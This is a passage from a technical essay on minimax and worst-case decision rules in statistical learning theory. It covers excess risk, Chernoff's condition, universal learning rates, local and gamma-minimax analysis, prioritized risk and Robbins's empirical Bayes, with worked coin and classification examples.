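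World A has so much influence on the first learner because nobody can do well there. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2012 essay pointed out the extreme case, in which some possible world ends in disaster whatever anyone does. Every plan then has the same worst case, so a decision-maker who looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer one plan to another. Steinhardt agreed, and thought the solution would probably have to include some Bayesian ideas. Measuring excess loss also solves this particular problem, because every plan has an excess loss of zero in a world where disaster is unavoidable.

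Another possibility is to leave such worlds out. In 1954, the mathematician John Milnor gave axioms that single out the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case payoff. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that this result depends on the payoff ranges in different states overlapping. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a decision-maker can ignore those bad states without violating the axioms.

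### Excess risk can also ignore good data

Subtracting the best result does not always prevent the problem with the ladder. Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that Savage's own version has the same flaw, as Sadler (2015) notes in *Minimax and the value of information*.

For example, suppose a patient has disease A, B or C, and a doctor can give one of three drugs. The table shows the probability that each drug cures each disease.

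| Drug | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The doctor's excess loss is the cure rate of the best drug for the disease minus the cure rate of the drug the doctor chooses. Choosing between drugs 1 and 2 by a fair coin flip gives an excess loss of 0.5 for all three diseases, and no rule has a smaller worst case.

Now suppose a test always detects disease C and wrongly reports it in only 1 in 1,000 patients who have A or B. If the doctor gives drug 3 when the test is positive, all patients with disease C recover instead of half. But the excess loss for A and B rises from 0.5 to 0.5005, so a minimax doctor ignores the test.

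The least favourable prior here gives A and B probability ½ each and rules out C. A doctor who believed that prior would treat every positive test as an error. But any other doctor who gave up a gain of 0.5 to avoid a loss of 0.0005 would be too pessimistic by any ordinary standard. This seems to me the clearest case for the critics, because it does not depend on raw loss or on a badly chosen class.

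### Chernoff's objection

Excess loss also depends on which predictors are available. Suppose the learner with predictors f and g gains a third, h, with a loss of 0.10 in world A and 0.90 in world B. The lowest loss in world A falls from 0.48 to 0.10, so the excess losses of f and g there each rise by 0.38.

| Predictor | Excess loss in A | Excess loss in B | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
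| f | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| g | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| h | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the learner cannot randomize over predictors, it now picks g. It preferred f when f and g were the only options, and it switched because of the addition of a predictor it does not use.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this in the 1950s. He thought an option that is best on a long list should still be best on a shorter list that includes it. The University of Washington problem set *Decisions Under Ignorance* calls this principle both "Chernoff's condition" and "Sen's α". The learner violates it by choosing g from the list of three and f from the list of two.

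If the learner may randomize, it uses f with probability 0.68 and h with probability 0.32, so h is no longer unused. But this does not answer the objection in general, because in other examples adding an option that the learner never uses still changes the probabilities of the old ones.

A better reply for learning theory is to keep the benchmark fixed. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues compare the learner with the best of all possible functions, including those the learner hasn't considered. If h is a possible function, the benchmark in world A was never more than 0.10, and the excess loss of f there was at least 0.40 from the start. With the benchmark fixed at 0.10 in world A and 0.05 in world B, the learner picks g from either list.

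The objection still applies when the benchmark is the best predictor in a class that researchers choose. If they add one predictor to the class, their ranking of the others may change. A fixed benchmark makes the learner's choices consistent, but someone still has to justify that benchmark.

### Minimax as a compromise between people

Savage replied to Chernoff's objection by treating minimax as a rule for groups. He thought that an individual could always use personal probabilities, but that a group whose members disagree needs another way to decide. Each member's probabilities determine how much worse the group's choice is than the option that member thinks best. Savage's group minimax rule makes the largest of these losses as small as possible. The rule takes the maximum over the members' opinions, so a group can use it without assuming that the world is hostile.

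In Savage's example, Peter is sure that 55% of a large electorate voted for a proposal, and Paul is sure that 55% voted against it. They have to make a joint bet on the result, and they can first look at 1,001 randomly chosen ballots. Under the minimax rule, they bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample. Each thinks the probability of losing the bet is about 0.0008, compared with 0.5 if they flipped a coin instead. Both can therefore accept the plan, although neither expects the ballots to change his mind.

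On this view, a new option can reasonably change the decision. Suppose one member of a group is sure of world A and another is sure of world B. When only f and g are available, the first member gives up only 0.02 by accepting f. Once h is available, the same member thinks accepting f means giving up 0.40. In Giocoli's account of Savage's reply, some members may prefer the new option, so the group may need a different compromise even if it does not adopt that option.

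Savage saw several problems with the group rule. It gives an opinion held by one person as much influence as one held by a hundred. Members might lie about their probabilities to influence the result. After Peter and Paul have seen the ballots, one of them will probably wish he could break the agreement. In 1961, Savage called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" and said that those who had hoped it would let them avoid Bayes' theorem had been disappointed.

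### Objections to the alternatives

A learner who minimizes the worst raw loss satisfies Chernoff's condition, because an option's worst loss doesn't depend on the other options. But the learner can be inconsistent in another way. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will replace its predictor with h after it has chosen. If it picks f, its expected loss is 0.30 in world A and 0.475 in world B. If it picks g, the losses are 0.29 and 0.65. The learner now prefers f, although it would prefer g if no replacement were possible. The replacement is h whichever predictor it picks, so it has no reason to switch. A learner who minimizes the worst excess loss over f and g picks f with or without the possible replacement.

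Chernoff's own requirements led to a rule that treats all states of the world as equally likely. For a finite list of states, this is a Bayesian rule with a uniform prior, and its results depend on how the possibilities are divided. For example, the probability that a coin is fair is ½ if the states are "fair" and "biased", but ⅓ if "biased" is split into "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails".

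Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a good criterion should have and notes that none of the commonly used criteria has all of them. Nordbrock shows that a refined version of Savage's rule has all eight under certain conditions on the decision problem, and shows by example that those conditions are necessary.

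## Fixing the distribution before the sample grows

So far, the learner and the world have played the excess-risk game at one known sample size n. To describe how fast excess risk falls as n grows, we must also decide whether the world picks its distribution before or after it learns n. In a minimax rate, the world picks afterwards, so the worst distribution for 100 examples may differ from the worst for 10,000. A learning curve shows a learner's expected error at each sample size under a single distribution, so the world has to pick before it learns n.

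### A coin whose bias changes with n

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability ½ + g or ½ − g, and the learner guesses the next toss by going with the majority of n earlier tosses. Guessing the less likely side has an excess risk of 2g. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, the majority points to the less likely side with probability at most exp(−2ng²). The excess risk is therefore at most

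2g · exp(−2ng²).

For the 0.7 and 0.3 coins, g is 0.2, and after 100 tosses the bound is 0.4 · exp(−8), or about 0.00013.

Now suppose the world chooses g after learning n. As g grows, a wrong guess becomes less likely but adds more excess risk. The bound is largest at g = 1/(2√n), where it equals 0.61/√n. With 100 tosses, the world would choose g = 0.05, and the bound would be 0.061.

| Tosses | g = 0.1 | g = 0.05 | g = 0.025 | Worst g for that n |
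|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.121 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| 400 | 0.00007 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1,600 | below 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.007 | 0.015 |

Each coin's column eventually falls exponentially. The last column takes its value from a different coin in each row, and it halves only when n quadruples. The exact worst case is smaller, about 0.17/√n, but falls at the same rate. By the two-point method, no other learner can improve on that rate.

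The world could also choose a prior before n is set. If g is uniform between 0 and ½, the average of the bound is almost exactly 1/n, and the exact average excess risk is about a quarter of that. This average falls more slowly than the curve for any single coin because, at every n, the prior includes some coins whose lean the learner cannot yet detect. The same learner has an exponential rate on each coin, a rate of 1/n on average under this prior, and 1/√n in the worst case.

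### Strong lower bounds

The lower bound for classes of finite VC dimension also relies on a distribution that changes with n, because its rare points have probability 1/(n + 1). Devroye and Lugosi (1995) noted that the bad distributions in such bounds vary with n, whereas an older theorem gives a single distribution on which a learner's error falls arbitrarily slowly.

Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, asked when a bound holds for one distribution. They call a sequence aₙ a strong minimax lower bound if, for every sequence of algorithms (one for each n), some fixed distribution keeps the expected error at or above aₙ for infinitely many n. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues use a similar idea to define individual rates. For a sequence bₙ, they consider

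min over (A₁, A₂, …) of max over w of limsup e(Aₙ, w)/bₙ,

where the limsup is the highest level that the ratio keeps approaching as n grows. The sequence bₙ is an individual upper rate if the result is finite and an individual lower rate if it is positive. They let the world choose a prior here instead of a single w. In either version, the world chooses once for all n.

Individual and minimax rates can differ greatly. In an example from Antos and Lugosi, the correct label is "yes" on some finite set of real numbers and "no" everywhere else. The learner predicts "yes" only for numbers it has already seen with that label. It errs only on "yes" numbers it has not seen, and there are finitely many of these, so its error falls exponentially on every distribution. But an adversary who knows n can spread the inputs over far more than n numbers and label them at random, so the minimax error is ½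 at every sample size.

In other classes, one distribution is hard at infinitely many sample sizes. Suppose the inputs lie on k separate line segments, and the learner must find a cut-off on each. Antos and Lugosi prove that for any sequence of algorithms, some fixed set of cut-offs keeps the error above (1 − ε)k/(2n) for infinitely many n, however small ε is. The class has VC dimension k, so this is about half the one-inclusion graph's upper bound.

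The proof draws the cut-offs uniformly at random, which gives an average error of about k/(2n) at every n. The coin with a random g shows that this average is not enough, so the proof also requires the worst error at each n to stay within a fixed multiple of the average. For the cut-offs, the part of the error that the proof tracks is never more than about four times its average. For the coin, the worst error is of order 1/√n and the average is of order 1/n, so the ratio grows without limit and the argument fails.

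### Three possible rates

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, determined which rates are possible for realizable problems with binary labels. In their definition, an algorithm learns a class at rate R if, for every realizable distribution, there are constants C and c such that its expected error is at most C · R(cn) for all n. The constants may depend on the distribution. The coin problem is not realizable, but its bound has this form, with R(n) = exp(−n), C = 2g and c = 2g².

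*A Theory of Universal Learning* proves that every class of at least three classifiers has one of three optimal rates: exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. An arbitrarily slow rate means that some learner's error goes to zero on every distribution, but for any learner and any rate that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

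The rate depends on whether the class has an infinite Littlestone tree. Such a tree is an endless plan for the world to choose inputs, where each choice depends on the yes-or-no answers to earlier inputs and every possible finite sequence of answers fits some classifier in the class. Classes without one have an exponential rate.

For example, consider the rules "yes if x is at least c", where x and c are positive whole numbers. If the world asks about 8 and the answer is "yes", then c is at most 8, so the questions soon run out. If x and c can be any real numbers, the world can keep asking forever about the point halfway between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes".

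We can see the exponential rate for whole numbers directly. The learner says "yes" to everything from the smallest "yes" in its data upwards, and "no" to the rest. Among the inputs that can occur and have the label "yes", one is the smallest. If that input has probability p, the learner's expected error is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, because it makes no more errors once it has seen that input. Real numbers need not have a smallest "yes", and the learner is typically left with a gap of about 1/n around the cut-off.

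The second condition lets the world ask about one input, then two at once, then three, and so on, and every pattern of answers must fit some classifier in the class. If the world can continue forever, the class has an infinite VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone) and its rate is arbitrarily slow. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have a rate of 1/n.

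| Class | Optimal rate on a fixed distribution | Minimax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on whole numbers | exponential | 1/n |
| Thresholds on real numbers | 1/n | 1/n |
| Any subset of one block, for separate blocks of 1, 2, 3, … inputs | exponential | error does not go to zero |
| All functions on the real line | arbitrarily slow | error does not go to zero |

In the third row, the learner can work out which block matters from a single "yes", and that block is finite. But if the distribution is chosen after n is known, the block can be much larger than the sample.

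The class of finite sets of real numbers in Antos and Lugosi's example has an infinite VCL tree, so Bousquet and colleagues would put it in the arbitrarily slow category. The two results don't conflict, because Antos and Lugosi require the true set to be finite, while Bousquet and colleagues also allow some infinite sets, provided that finite sets come arbitrarily close to zero error.

The learner that achieves an exponential rate in general treats the training data as an online prediction problem. If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, some strategy makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence. It is impossible to tell when the last mistake will come, so the learner runs the strategy on many separate batches of data and combines the results. For some classes with an exponential rate, a learner that picks any classifier that fits the data can be arbitrarily slow.

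The theorem gives no information about the constants C and c. *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) partly fills this gap with a number d called the VCL dimension. If d is finite, some learner's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of d/n plus C · exp(−cn), and only the second term depends on the distribution. If d is positive, then for every learner there is a distribution on which its error is at least a smaller multiple of d/n for infinitely many n. This answers Antos and Lugosi's question for all classes of finite VC dimension.

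### Noisy labels and more than two labels

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend the theory. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, drop the assumption that some classifier is nearly perfect, and find four possible rates for excess risk:

- Finite classes have an exponential rate. The coin problem belongs here, since the only classifiers are "always heads" and "always tails".
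- Infinite classes with no infinite Littlestone tree come as close to an exponential rate as one likes without reaching it.
- Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have a rate slightly faster than 1/√n.
- The remaining classes have arbitrarily slow rates.

For comparison, the minimax excess risk in such problems shrinks at the rate 1/√n if the VC dimension is finite, and otherwise does not go to zero. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) studies the same setting for learners that choose the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data.

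Brukhim, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning*, study an intermediate order. The world first fixes the distribution of the inputs, then the constants in the learner's guarantee are set, and the world chooses the labelling rule last. This order suits a hospital that collects radiology images before it decides which condition to detect. The possible rates are again exponential, 1/n and arbitrarily slow. With two labels, a fixed rate is possible in this order only for classes of finite VC dimension, which already have a minimax guarantee. With unlimited labels, some classes have an exponential rate in this order but no minimax guarantee.

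Other work applies the approach outside ordinary classification. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) considers online learners who know all the inputs in advance, and *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) considers sellers.

### One learner for both standards

*Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies whether a learner can have both the best minimax rate and the best rate on each fixed distribution, for squared loss and excess risk measured against the best of M given predictors. Picking the predictor with the smallest loss on the data gives an exponential rate on each distribution, because the best predictor is very likely to have the smallest loss once the sample is large. But the worst-case excess risk of this method is at least of order √(log M/n), while the minimax rate is log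 M/n. A learner has to average predictors to reach the minimax rate, and many averaging methods reduce the weight on bad predictors too slowly to have an exponential rate. Q-aggregation, whose weights take account of how much the predictors disagree, achieves both rates.

With infinitely many predictors, a learner may be unable to achieve both guarantees. Høgsgaard and colleagues construct a class in which it must weaken one to strengthen the other. For example, if the learner keeps its excess risk below a small multiple of 1/√n on every distribution with high probability, then on some fixed distribution its chance of missing the best predictor falls no faster than exp(−c√n), for some constant c, along an infinite sequence of sample sizes. Whether the distribution is fixed before or after n is chosen therefore affects which algorithm a learner should use, as well as how we describe its performance.

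### Exchanging the order for limiting rates

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that the information term falls in proportion to 1/n in smooth families, but their proof holds the prior fixed. In the minimax game, the world may pick a new prior for each n, so they turn to individual rates.

In their Theorem 8, the world must keep one prior for all n, and the individual upper rates are 1/n for squared loss and 1/√n for other bounded losses. As with their earlier upper bounds, the proof solves the problem for each prior and then exchanges the order of play, but the payoff is now the limiting ratio of excess risk to bₙ rather than the excess risk at a given n.

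The exchange needs the extra assumption that the limiting ratio itself satisfies the conditions of a minimax theorem. The conditions that work at each n do not guarantee this. Under them, the excess risk changes by at most B(n + 2) times the total variation distance between two distributions. The factor B(n + 2) grows with n, and dividing by bₙ makes it grow faster. A limit of continuous functions can also be discontinuous. For example, if we multiply the majority rule's excess risk by 1.02ⁿ, the product goes to zero for coins with g above about 0.1 and to infinity for coins with a smaller positive g.

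Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest that the assumption holds, for example, when the set of priors is compact in total variation and the limits exist. But two priors that put all their weight on different distributions are at total variation distance 1, so the set of all priors is compact in this sense only when W is finite. The smooth families in Theorem 8 have a continuous range of parameters, so the theorem requires either a smaller set of priors, such as the mixtures of a fixed, finite set of priors, or another argument for the exchange.

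The conclusion can still be true without the exchange. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability t, the share of heads in n tosses has an excess risk of t(1 − t)/n under squared loss, so 1/n is an upper rate for every coin. Individual lower rates don't require the exchange either, because a bound that holds for any algorithm under a fixed prior applies to every sequence of algorithms.

### What a rate promises at a given sample size

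If the constants in a rate depend on an unknown distribution, the rate gives no guarantee at a particular n. A learner who knows only that its excess risk falls exponentially on every coin cannot tell whether 100 tosses are enough, because that depends on g. In the more extreme case of the blocks of inputs, every learning curve falls exponentially, but the error on some distributions is still close to ½ after a million examples.

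Bousquet and colleagues reply that practitioners can observe the curve by training on samples of increasing size from one source and measuring the error on new data. Nobody observes the minimax curve, because that would require sampling from many sources and taking the worst result at each n. This is a good reason to study individual curves, but a measured curve covers only the sample sizes already tried. Someone setting a budget before collecting data needs a bound they can use without knowing the constants. Brukhim and colleagues use this point to argue for their intermediate order, since the hospital may know a lot about its images before it knows the labels.

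### Local minimax risk

If the world has to stay at one known distribution, the learner's excess risk is always 0. Local minimax analysis instead lets the world choose any distribution within a short distance of a fixed one, called the centre. This distance shrinks as the sample size n grows, usually in proportion to 1/√n, so that even a large sample can't reliably identify which distribution the world chose.

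Suppose the learner sees n tosses of a coin and has to guess the next one, and the world may shift the coin's bias by up to 1/√n from a fixed centre. If the centre is a fair coin, the world can make it slightly favour heads or tails, and the local minimax excess risk is of order 1/√n. If the centre is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and n is more than 25, every coin in the neighbourhood favours heads, so the learner can guess heads and have no excess risk. The global rate of 1/√n therefore comes entirely from coins that are nearly fair.

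Local analysis also changes how forecasts compare under squared loss. For large samples and wide neighbourhoods, the local minimax excess risk around a coin with bias t is about t(1 − t)/n, which the observed share of heads achieves. The global minimax forecast matches this only near t = ½.

*Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* applies this approach to decisions. Suppose a decision-maker picks a point (w₁, w₂) in a disc of radius 1 and receives w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂, where μ is the unknown mean of normally distributed data with variance 1 in each direction. The best point is on the edge of the disc, in the direction of μ. If μ has length 1, the sample mean's direction is off by about 1/√n radians. An error of θ radians reduces the payoff by about θ²/2, so the average shortfall is about 1/(2n), or 0.005 for 100 observations. Around μ = 0, the mean can have length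 1/√n and point in any direction, and the worst-case average shortfall is of order 1/√n. The global minimax value for 100 observations is at least 0.037.

Other shapes give other rates, and the paper describes a single set of options with local rates of 1/√n, 1/n and 1/n² around different means. The fastest rate occurs where the set's edge bends so sharply that the best point hardly moves when the mean does. The local benchmark allows the learner to know the centre, but a learner without that knowledge can still achieve all three rates by treating the sample mean as the true mean.

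This changes if the world may alter the whole distribution, not only its mean. The paper limits the change to a relative entropy proportional to 1/n, where relative entropy measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions. The world can then make extreme observations slightly more common. In one example, the local minimax rate is 1/n², but the sample mean achieves only 1/n because a rare extreme value can shift it by a large amount. Cutting off extreme values before averaging achieves the 1/n² rate.

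## Protecting against a limited set of priors

Local minimax analysis keeps the world close to one distribution. We can also restrict the priors the world may use. This suits a learner who knows something about which distributions are likely, but not enough to settle on one prior. The learner finds each algorithm's highest average excess risk over all the priors that fit its knowledge, and picks the algorithm for which this is lowest.

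Statisticians call this approach gamma-minimax, after the Greek letter Γ that stands for the set of priors. The learner solves

min over A of max over P in Γ of e(A, P).

*Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) credits the idea to Herbert Robbins, who proposed it in 1951. If Γ contains a single prior, the solution is the Bayes rule for that prior, because the world has no choice to make. If Γ contains every prior, the solution is a minimax rule, because the world can put all its weight on the worst distribution.

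Suppose, in the example of the 0.7 and 0.3 coins, that the learner has no flips and knows only that the probability that the coin is the 0.7 one is between 0.6 and 0.9. Always guessing 1 then has an average excess risk of at most 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and no other rule has a better guarantee. If the probability could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, the set would include the even prior, which is least favourable. The learner would then have to guess at random, with an excess risk of 0.2, the same as if it knew nothing about the prior.

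### Knowing that most coins are nearly fair

A learner often knows an average under the prior without knowing the whole prior. Suppose it will forecast a coin of unknown bias t under squared loss after 100 tosses, and knows that most coins are nearly fair and a few are not. It can express this by requiring that the average of (t − ½)² over coins be at most 0.01. One prior that meets this condition makes 96% of coins fair and 4% two-headed. Another gives every coin a bias of either 0.4 or 0.6.

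The forecast (S + a)/(n + 2a) has the same average excess risk under all priors that agree on the average of (t − ½)². If that average is v, the excess risk formula from the earlier coin example becomes

[n(¼ − v) + 4a²v]/(n + 2a)².

The Beta(12, 12) prior has v = 0.01, and its Bayes forecast is (S + 12)/124. This forecast has an average excess risk of 0.00194 under every prior with v = 0.01, and less if v is smaller. Its highest average excess risk over Γ is therefore its average under Beta(12, 12), the prior for which it is the Bayes rule. The earlier test for minimax rules also works when the priors are limited to Γ, so the forecast is gamma-minimax.

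This improves on the minimax forecast's excess risk of 0.00207 by only 6%. If the learner can lower the limit on v from 0.01 to 0.0025, the solution is (S + 49.5)/199, and the guaranteed excess risk falls to 0.00124. If the limit is above 1/44, or about 0.023, the set includes Beta(5, 5), and knowing the limit doesn't help the learner.

These guarantees hold only on average over coins. On a two-headed coin, the forecast (S + 12)/124 has an excess risk of 0.0094, and (S + 49.5)/199 has an excess risk of 0.062. The learner accepts these risks because the condition limits how common such coins can be.

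Qiu and Luedtke use conditions of this kind, which can also limit the probability that an unknown quantity lies in a given interval. They argue that stating a few such conditions is no harder than specifying a full prior, and often easier. Their programs compute gamma-minimax rules on finer and finer grids of distributions, much like the programs that search for least favourable priors. In one test problem, they predict how many new species a further sample of organisms would contain. This is very hard when the further sample is larger than the first, so they expect prior knowledge to help a lot in that case.

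### A cap on the worst case

A learner may have a favourite prior but worry that it is wrong. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise. The learner decides how far its worst-case risk may rise above the minimax value. Among the rules that stay within this cap, it picks the one with the lowest average risk under its favourite prior.

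The table shows the trade-off for forecasts of the form (S + a)/(n + 2a) after 100 tosses, when the guessed prior is uniform.

| a | Average excess risk under the uniform prior | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00163 | 0.00240 |
| 2 | 0.00166 | 0.00231 |
| 3 | 0.00175 | 0.00222 |
| 5 | 0.00207 | 0.00207 |

The first row is the Bayes forecast and the last is the minimax forecast. A learner can get most of the benefit of the prior with a moderate increase in the worst case. Using a = 2 lowers the average by 19% and raises the worst case 12% above the minimax value. Going on to a = 1 lowers the average by only another 2% and raises the worst case by another 4%.

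The exact solution for a given cap does not have this form, and its average is slightly lower than the one in the table. But no forecast has an average below 0.00163, so a learner with the cap 0.00231 could lower its average by at most another 2%.

The compromise is closely related to gamma-minimax. Suppose the learner thinks its prior P describes a share λ of cases, and knows nothing about the rest. Then Γ consists of all mixtures λP + (1 − λ)Q, where Q can be any prior. The world will choose the Q that puts all its weight on the worst distribution, so the worst average for an algorithm A is

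λ e(A, P) + (1 − λ) max over w of e(A, w).

An algorithm that minimizes this sum also solves Hodges and Lehmann's problem when the cap is set at that algorithm's worst case. This is because any other algorithm with a lower average under P and a worst case that is no higher would have a lower sum. With a uniform P, the best of the four forecasts in the table is a = 2 when λ = 0.7 and a = 1 when λ = 0.9.

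Choosing λ may be easier than choosing a cap, because λ measures how much the learner trusts its prior. But the cap holds for every coin, even if the learner was wrong to trust its prior.

### Caring less about unlikely distributions

Majumdar uses a prior to decide how much each distribution should count in the worst case. The measure, called prioritized risk, is

min over A of max over w of π(w) × R(A, w),

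where R(A, w) is the learner's risk on w and π(w) is a weight that is high for the distributions the learner expects. The weights need not add up to 1. If they are all 1, the measure is ordinary minimax risk.

If a learner keeps the product of π(w) and its risk on w at or below ε, that risk is at most ε/π(w). The guarantee is therefore stronger for values of w with higher prior probability. Unlike a Bayesian average, it doesn't assume that w is drawn from π.

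In the two-coin game without flips, suppose the first coin has weight 0.9 and the second has weight 0.1. A learner who guesses 1 with probability q has a weighted excess risk of 0.9 × 0.4(1 − q) on the first coin and 0.1 × 0.4q on the second. The larger of the two is minimized at q = 0.9, where both equal 0.036. The Bayes rule for a prior with these weights always guesses 1, so its weighted excess risk is 0 on the first coin and 0.04 on the second.

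The learner that guesses 1 with probability 0.9 has an excess risk of 0.04 on the first coin and 0.36 on the second. Its average under the prior is 0.072, compared with 0.04 for the Bayes rule. It has a slightly better guarantee than the Bayes rule on the unlikely coin but a worse result on the likely one, so someone who trusts the prior would not choose it.

Majumdar mainly studies limits that apply to every learner. If the prioritized risk is at least β, every learner has some distribution on which the weight times the risk is at least β. In the two-coin game β is 0.036, so a learner whose risk is below 0.04 on the likely coin must have a risk of at least 0.36 on the other. Majumdar adapts the two-point method and other standard techniques to prove such limits in larger problems.

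In one of Majumdar's examples, the learner estimates a coin's bias under absolute error, with weights that fall steadily from 2 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. Bayesian inference with these weights as the prior does better on prioritized risk than Bayesian inference with a uniform prior, but Majumdar constructs another learner that does better still.

Prioritized risk multiplies the loss by a weight, so it is ordinary minimax risk with a different loss function. Hoff's weighted loss for the coin, for example, puts the largest weights on lopsided coins. Choosing the weights, like choosing a loss function, therefore means deciding how much an error matters in each case.

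### An explicit learner from a central prior

The explicit algorithm that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give for a limited set of priors uses the prior at the centre of the set.

Relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far a prior P is from another prior P₀. It is the average of log(P/P₀) under P. The central prior is the P₀ in the set that minimizes the largest divergence of any member P from P₀, and this minimized value is the radius r. For the two coins, if the first coin's probability can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the central prior gives each coin probability 1/2 and the radius is 0.37 nats. If the set contains all priors on the two coins, the radius is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

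The learner treats the central prior as correct and predicts with a random draw from its posterior, as in the proof of the Bayesian bound. Theorem 9 bounds its average excess risk under every prior in the set. For losses between 0 and B, the bound is

B√((I + r/n)/2),

where I is the largest value, over the set, of the information that the true distribution would still give about the next output. The earlier Bayesian bound was B√(I/2), so r/n is the price of not knowing which prior in the set is correct.

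The proof of this bound contains an error. The extra term should be the average divergence between the posterior from the true prior and the posterior from the central one, which the proof wrongly bounds by r/n. The examples may barely reduce this divergence. Suppose the set contains only two priors, which give the first coin probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence between them is 1.76 nats. After two flips, the posteriors still differ by 1.36 nats on average, while r/2 is only 0.88. The rest of the argument supports a bound with the remaining divergence in place of r/n. That divergence is never more than r, but how fast it falls depends on the problem.

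The radius can also be infinite. If a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1 and the set contains every prior, then any central prior gives some biases arbitrarily little probability. A prior concentrated on such a bias is arbitrarily far from the centre. The theorem therefore can't replace the existence proof for the full minimax game.

Theorems 10 and 11 apply the method to least squares. The output is a weighted sum of d known features plus normal noise, and the learner has to find the weights. Each prior in the set is a normal distribution over the weights, with variance σ² in every direction and a mean at most a distance c from zero. The central prior has mean zero. Two normal distributions with this variance whose means are a distance c apart have a KL divergence of c²/(2σ²), so this is the radius. (Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues print c/(2σ²).)

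Theorem 10 gives the posterior. Under the central prior, its mean is the regularized least squares estimate, a standard method that penalizes large weights. Under squared loss, averaging over the posterior is at least as good as using a random draw from it, so any bound for the random draw also covers regularized least squares. Theorem 11 gives a bound of order √(d log n/n).

We can compare this bound with exact values in a simple case. Suppose the learner measures one unknown quantity 100 times, the noise and the prior both have variance 1, and the prior's mean is at most 3 from zero. Regularized least squares divides the sum of the measurements by 101. Its average excess risk is 0.0099 if the prior's mean is 0 and 0.0108 if it is 3, so not knowing the mean raises this risk by at most 9%. The radius r is 4.5 nats, and the remaining divergence after n measurements is 4.5/(n + 1), which is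 less than r/n, so the term r/n is justified here. With noisier measurements the divergence can exceed r/n, but it still falls in proportion to 1/n.

The bound in Theorem 11, with the corrected radius, is about 3.8 in this case, hundreds of times the true value. The method does very well here, and the bound is loose mainly because it relies on a general inequality that does not use many of the special properties of squared loss.

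### Learning the prior from many similar problems

Robbins also found a way to avoid guessing the prior when the learner faces many problems of the same form. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (Koenker and Gu, 2024) explains it with Robbins's 1951 example. Each of n unknown numbers is either 1 or −1. The learner gets one measurement of each, with normal noise of variance 1, and has to say which are positive. Its loss is the share it gets wrong.

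For a single number, the minimax rule is to guess 1 if the measurement is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its error rate is 0.159 whether the number is 1 or −1, and the least favourable prior makes the two equally likely. Robbins showed that using this rule for every number is also minimax for the whole batch.

But if most of the measurements are negative, the learner has good evidence that most of the numbers are −1. If it knew that a share p of them were positive, it would guess "positive" only when

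measurement + ½ log(p/(1 − p)) > 0.

For p = 0.1, the measurement has to be above 1.10 instead of 0. The error rate is then about 0.070, less than half the minimax rule's. For p = 0.75, the error rate is about 20% lower than the minimax rule's.

The learner doesn't know p but can estimate it by adding 1 to the average measurement and dividing by 2, because the average of the numbers is 2p − 1. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate is typically off by about 0.016. If p is 0.1, being off by that much raises the error rate by only about 0.0003.

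The learner also loses very little when the minimax assumption was right. If p is ½ and the estimate is 0.516, the error rate rises from 0.1587 to 0.1588. This is a much better trade-off than Hodges and Lehmann's for a single coin, since the worst case barely rises and the average improves greatly whenever the numbers are lopsided. *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions* describes Robbins's result as showing that, whatever the true numbers are, the rule's risk for large enough n is close to that of the best "simple" rule, one that treats every measurement in the same fixed way.

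Suppose the learner applies the same fixed rule to every measurement in a batch where a fraction p of the numbers are 1 and the rest are −1. Its expected loss, averaged over the batch, is p times its expected loss on a 1 plus (1 − p) times its expected loss on a −1. This equals the Bayes risk for a single number whose prior probability of being 1 is p. The prior therefore describes the batch, and the learner can check it against the data without believing that the numbers were drawn from a prior.

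The problems can concern different subjects. Robbins said that one measurement could come from a butterfly in Ecuador and the next from an oyster in Maryland. Koenker and Gu call this a bit disingenuous, since the measurements must still have the same kind of error and the learner must care about the average loss across them.

With p = 0.1, the learned rule's error rate falls from 0.159 to 0.018 on the −1s but rises from 0.159 to 0.54 on the 1s. If the 1s are patients with a rare disease, the rule misses more than half of them. A doctor who must give each patient a guarantee, rather than do well on average, has a reason to keep the minimax rule or to assign a larger loss to missed cases.

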